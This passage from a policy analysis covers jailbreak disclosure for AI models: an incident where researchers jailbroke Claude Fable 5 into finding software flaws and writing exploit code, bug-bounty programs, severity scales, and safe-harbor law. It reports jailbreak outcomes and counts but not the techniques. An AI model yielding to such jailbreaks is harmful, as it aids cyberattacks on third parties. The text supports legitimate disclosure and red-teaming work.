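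Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse that would check researchers' identities, grade their reports, and notify every affected developer at once. An unaffiliated researcher could then pass one identity check instead of several and wouldn't need to join a university. The CERT Coordination Center has done similar work for software since 1988, taking reports of flaws and arranging fixes with the companies affected. In July 2026 a group of university researchers released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems to the center. The tool still depends on developers choosing to take part.

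### Claude Fable 5 in June and July 2026

Anthropic opened one of its reporting programs to everyone after a jailbreak report led to the temporary withdrawal of its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. It had released both on June 9, 2026. Mythos 5 was the same model with fewer safeguards, for a small number of trusted partners.

Amazon researchers found a way to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The US government learned of their report, and on June 12 it imposed export controls that required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic couldn't reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone.

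The suspension stopped people who were looking for other flaws. In *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, Hall (2026) wrote that 0DIN, which tests models for jailbreaks, had found 11 known jailbreaks that worked on Fable 5 on the model's first day, but lost access before it could try new ones. Hall also reported a large improvement over Anthropic's earlier models, with 130 jailbreaks working against Claude Opus 4.7 and 91 against Opus 4.8.

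Over the next two weeks, Anthropic reviewed the report with the government and Amazon. Weaker models could do the same things, but Anthropic still trained the classifier, which it says blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and users regained access to Fable 5 the next day.

Anthropic also launched an unpaid HackerOne program for jailbreaks that get Fable 5 to help with cyberattacks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that anyone can submit one without signing a nondisclosure agreement. Researchers may publish their findings after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic, and may tell other developers whose models have the same flaw.

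To grade the reports, Anthropic and its partners drafted a public severity scale from 0 to 4. The score depends on how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily they could find it. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that leads a model to discover the Log4Shell software flaw. It would have been serious in December 2021 but would score zero now, because every security scanner detects that flaw. An independent reviewer can also apply the published scale when a researcher and a developer disagree.

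The program shows that a developer can invite strangers to report jailbreaks and let them publish while keeping its safeguards running, but not that this is safe or produces better fixes. Amazon, a partner of Anthropic, found the flaw, and Anthropic had built the new classifier before it opened the program. Anthropic's announcements don't include figures on submissions or impostors because the program was just starting.

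The announcements also contain no promise to protect participants' accounts. Anthropic's usage policy exempts people with prior authorization, and an open invitation may count as authorization, but a cautious researcher would want Anthropic to confirm that it does.

The episode also gives developers a reason to be wary of outside testing. Anthropic lost nearly three weeks of access to its flagship model because of a report of a jailbreak it considered minor. If governments respond this way to minor findings, a developer may prefer that people not look for them, even if testing would improve safety. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think the same government pressure explains why Anthropic opened its cyber program to everyone but required a nondisclosure agreement for its weapons program.

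### Precedents in software security

Software companies have had to deal with uninvited testers for much longer. Every three years, the US Copyright Office considers exemptions from Section 1201, the copyright law against breaking digital locks. One existing exemption protects security research. In October 2026, the Office proposed renewing all the existing exemptions except one on repairing medical devices (*Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*).

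IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) reports that researchers also asked for an exemption to study the trustworthiness of AI systems, but the Copyright Office refused. Its head, Shira Perlmutter, concluded that researchers' difficulties came from "third-party control of online platforms" and not from Section 1201, according to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*. Another federal agency, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, had supported an exemption.

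The Copyright Office's refusal was partly good news for researchers. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* reports that the Hacking Policy Council had wanted the office to confirm that researchers' techniques don't violate Section 1201, and was pleased that it did. If that reading is right, researchers have less to fear from copyright law than Longpre and colleagues suggested in March 2024. The main obstacle for researchers is then the developers' control of accounts, which a copyright exemption can't change.

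In 2022 the Justice Department announced it would no longer prosecute good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, said this policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research", according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. The department's definition refers to a "security flaw or vulnerability", and a chatbot that gives racist answers may not have one. The policy also applies only to prosecutors, so a company can still sue researchers or close their accounts.

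HackerOne tried to cover the remaining AI research with a standard promise that companies can adopt. A company that adopts it agrees not to take legal action over good-faith research, to grant limited exemptions from its terms of service, and to support researchers if someone else makes a claim against them (HackerOne, 2026). The promise applies only to systems the company owns or controls.

HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* adds that a company shouldn't withdraw protection retroactively or decide on its own whether someone acted in good faith. Research done for extortion doesn't qualify for protection. Protection should apply by default, because researchers who get it only when they submit a report can't be sure their earlier work is covered.

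Under its May bug bounty policy, Anthropic promises only that it won't take legal action, and it reserves "final and sole discretion" over who is acting in good faith. GitHub, which hosts software projects, treats research under its bounty program as authorized and grants a limited exemption from its site policies. HackerOne's description of its AI safe harbor doesn't mention account bans, though an exemption from the terms would remove one ground for them.

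An impostor is more dangerous among jailbreak testers than among testers of most other software flaws, because the usual proof of a jailbreak is a harmful answer. A tester who finds a hole in a database can often prove it without taking anyone's data. Anthropic's bounty policy allows testers to exploit a flaw only as far as they must to prove that it exists, but an impostor could follow every rule and still obtain instructions for a weapon. Developers could reduce this risk by giving testers harmless questions that the filters treat as dangerous, so that an answer would prove the flaw without giving anyone harmful information.

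### Evidence that abusers have exploited such protections

Nobody seems to have measured whether attacks on software increased after these protections took effect, or how many criminals have tried to use them as cover. Longpre and colleagues believe the benefits of a safe harbor would outweigh any added misuse, but they acknowledge that the question needs more empirical study. Their claim that judging conduct afterwards wouldn't encourage abuse relies on the reasoning in an earlier proposal about social media research, not on data.

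The copyright renewals provide some indirect evidence that researchers can be exempted without sheltering abusers. Companies had until September 28, 2026, to object, and the Copyright Office found meaningful opposition only to the exemption for medical device repair. If criminals had been hiding behind the security research exemption, software makers would have had reason and opportunity to complain. HackerOne enables its older safe harbor by default in new programs, and names General Motors and Britain's Ministry of Defence among the organizations that offer such protection. These organizations would probably have dropped it if it had caused serious trouble, though HackerOne sells these programs and has little reason to publicize failures.

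This evidence mostly concerns protection from legal action. Criminals were attacking software without permission before the exemptions existed, so they gained very little from promises not to sue researchers. The same should be true if AI developers promise not to sue. A promise not to close accounts is harder to justify with these precedents, because it would let an impostor keep access they would otherwise lose.

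A developer could test that promise on a small scale. Suppose 2,000 people registered to test its safeguards, and it investigated 200 of them at random and found no impostors. If its investigators could recognize an impostor, the developer could be 95% confident that fewer than about 30 of the 2,000 (1.5%) were impostors. Thirty might be acceptable in a program about hate speech, but far too many in one about biological weapons.
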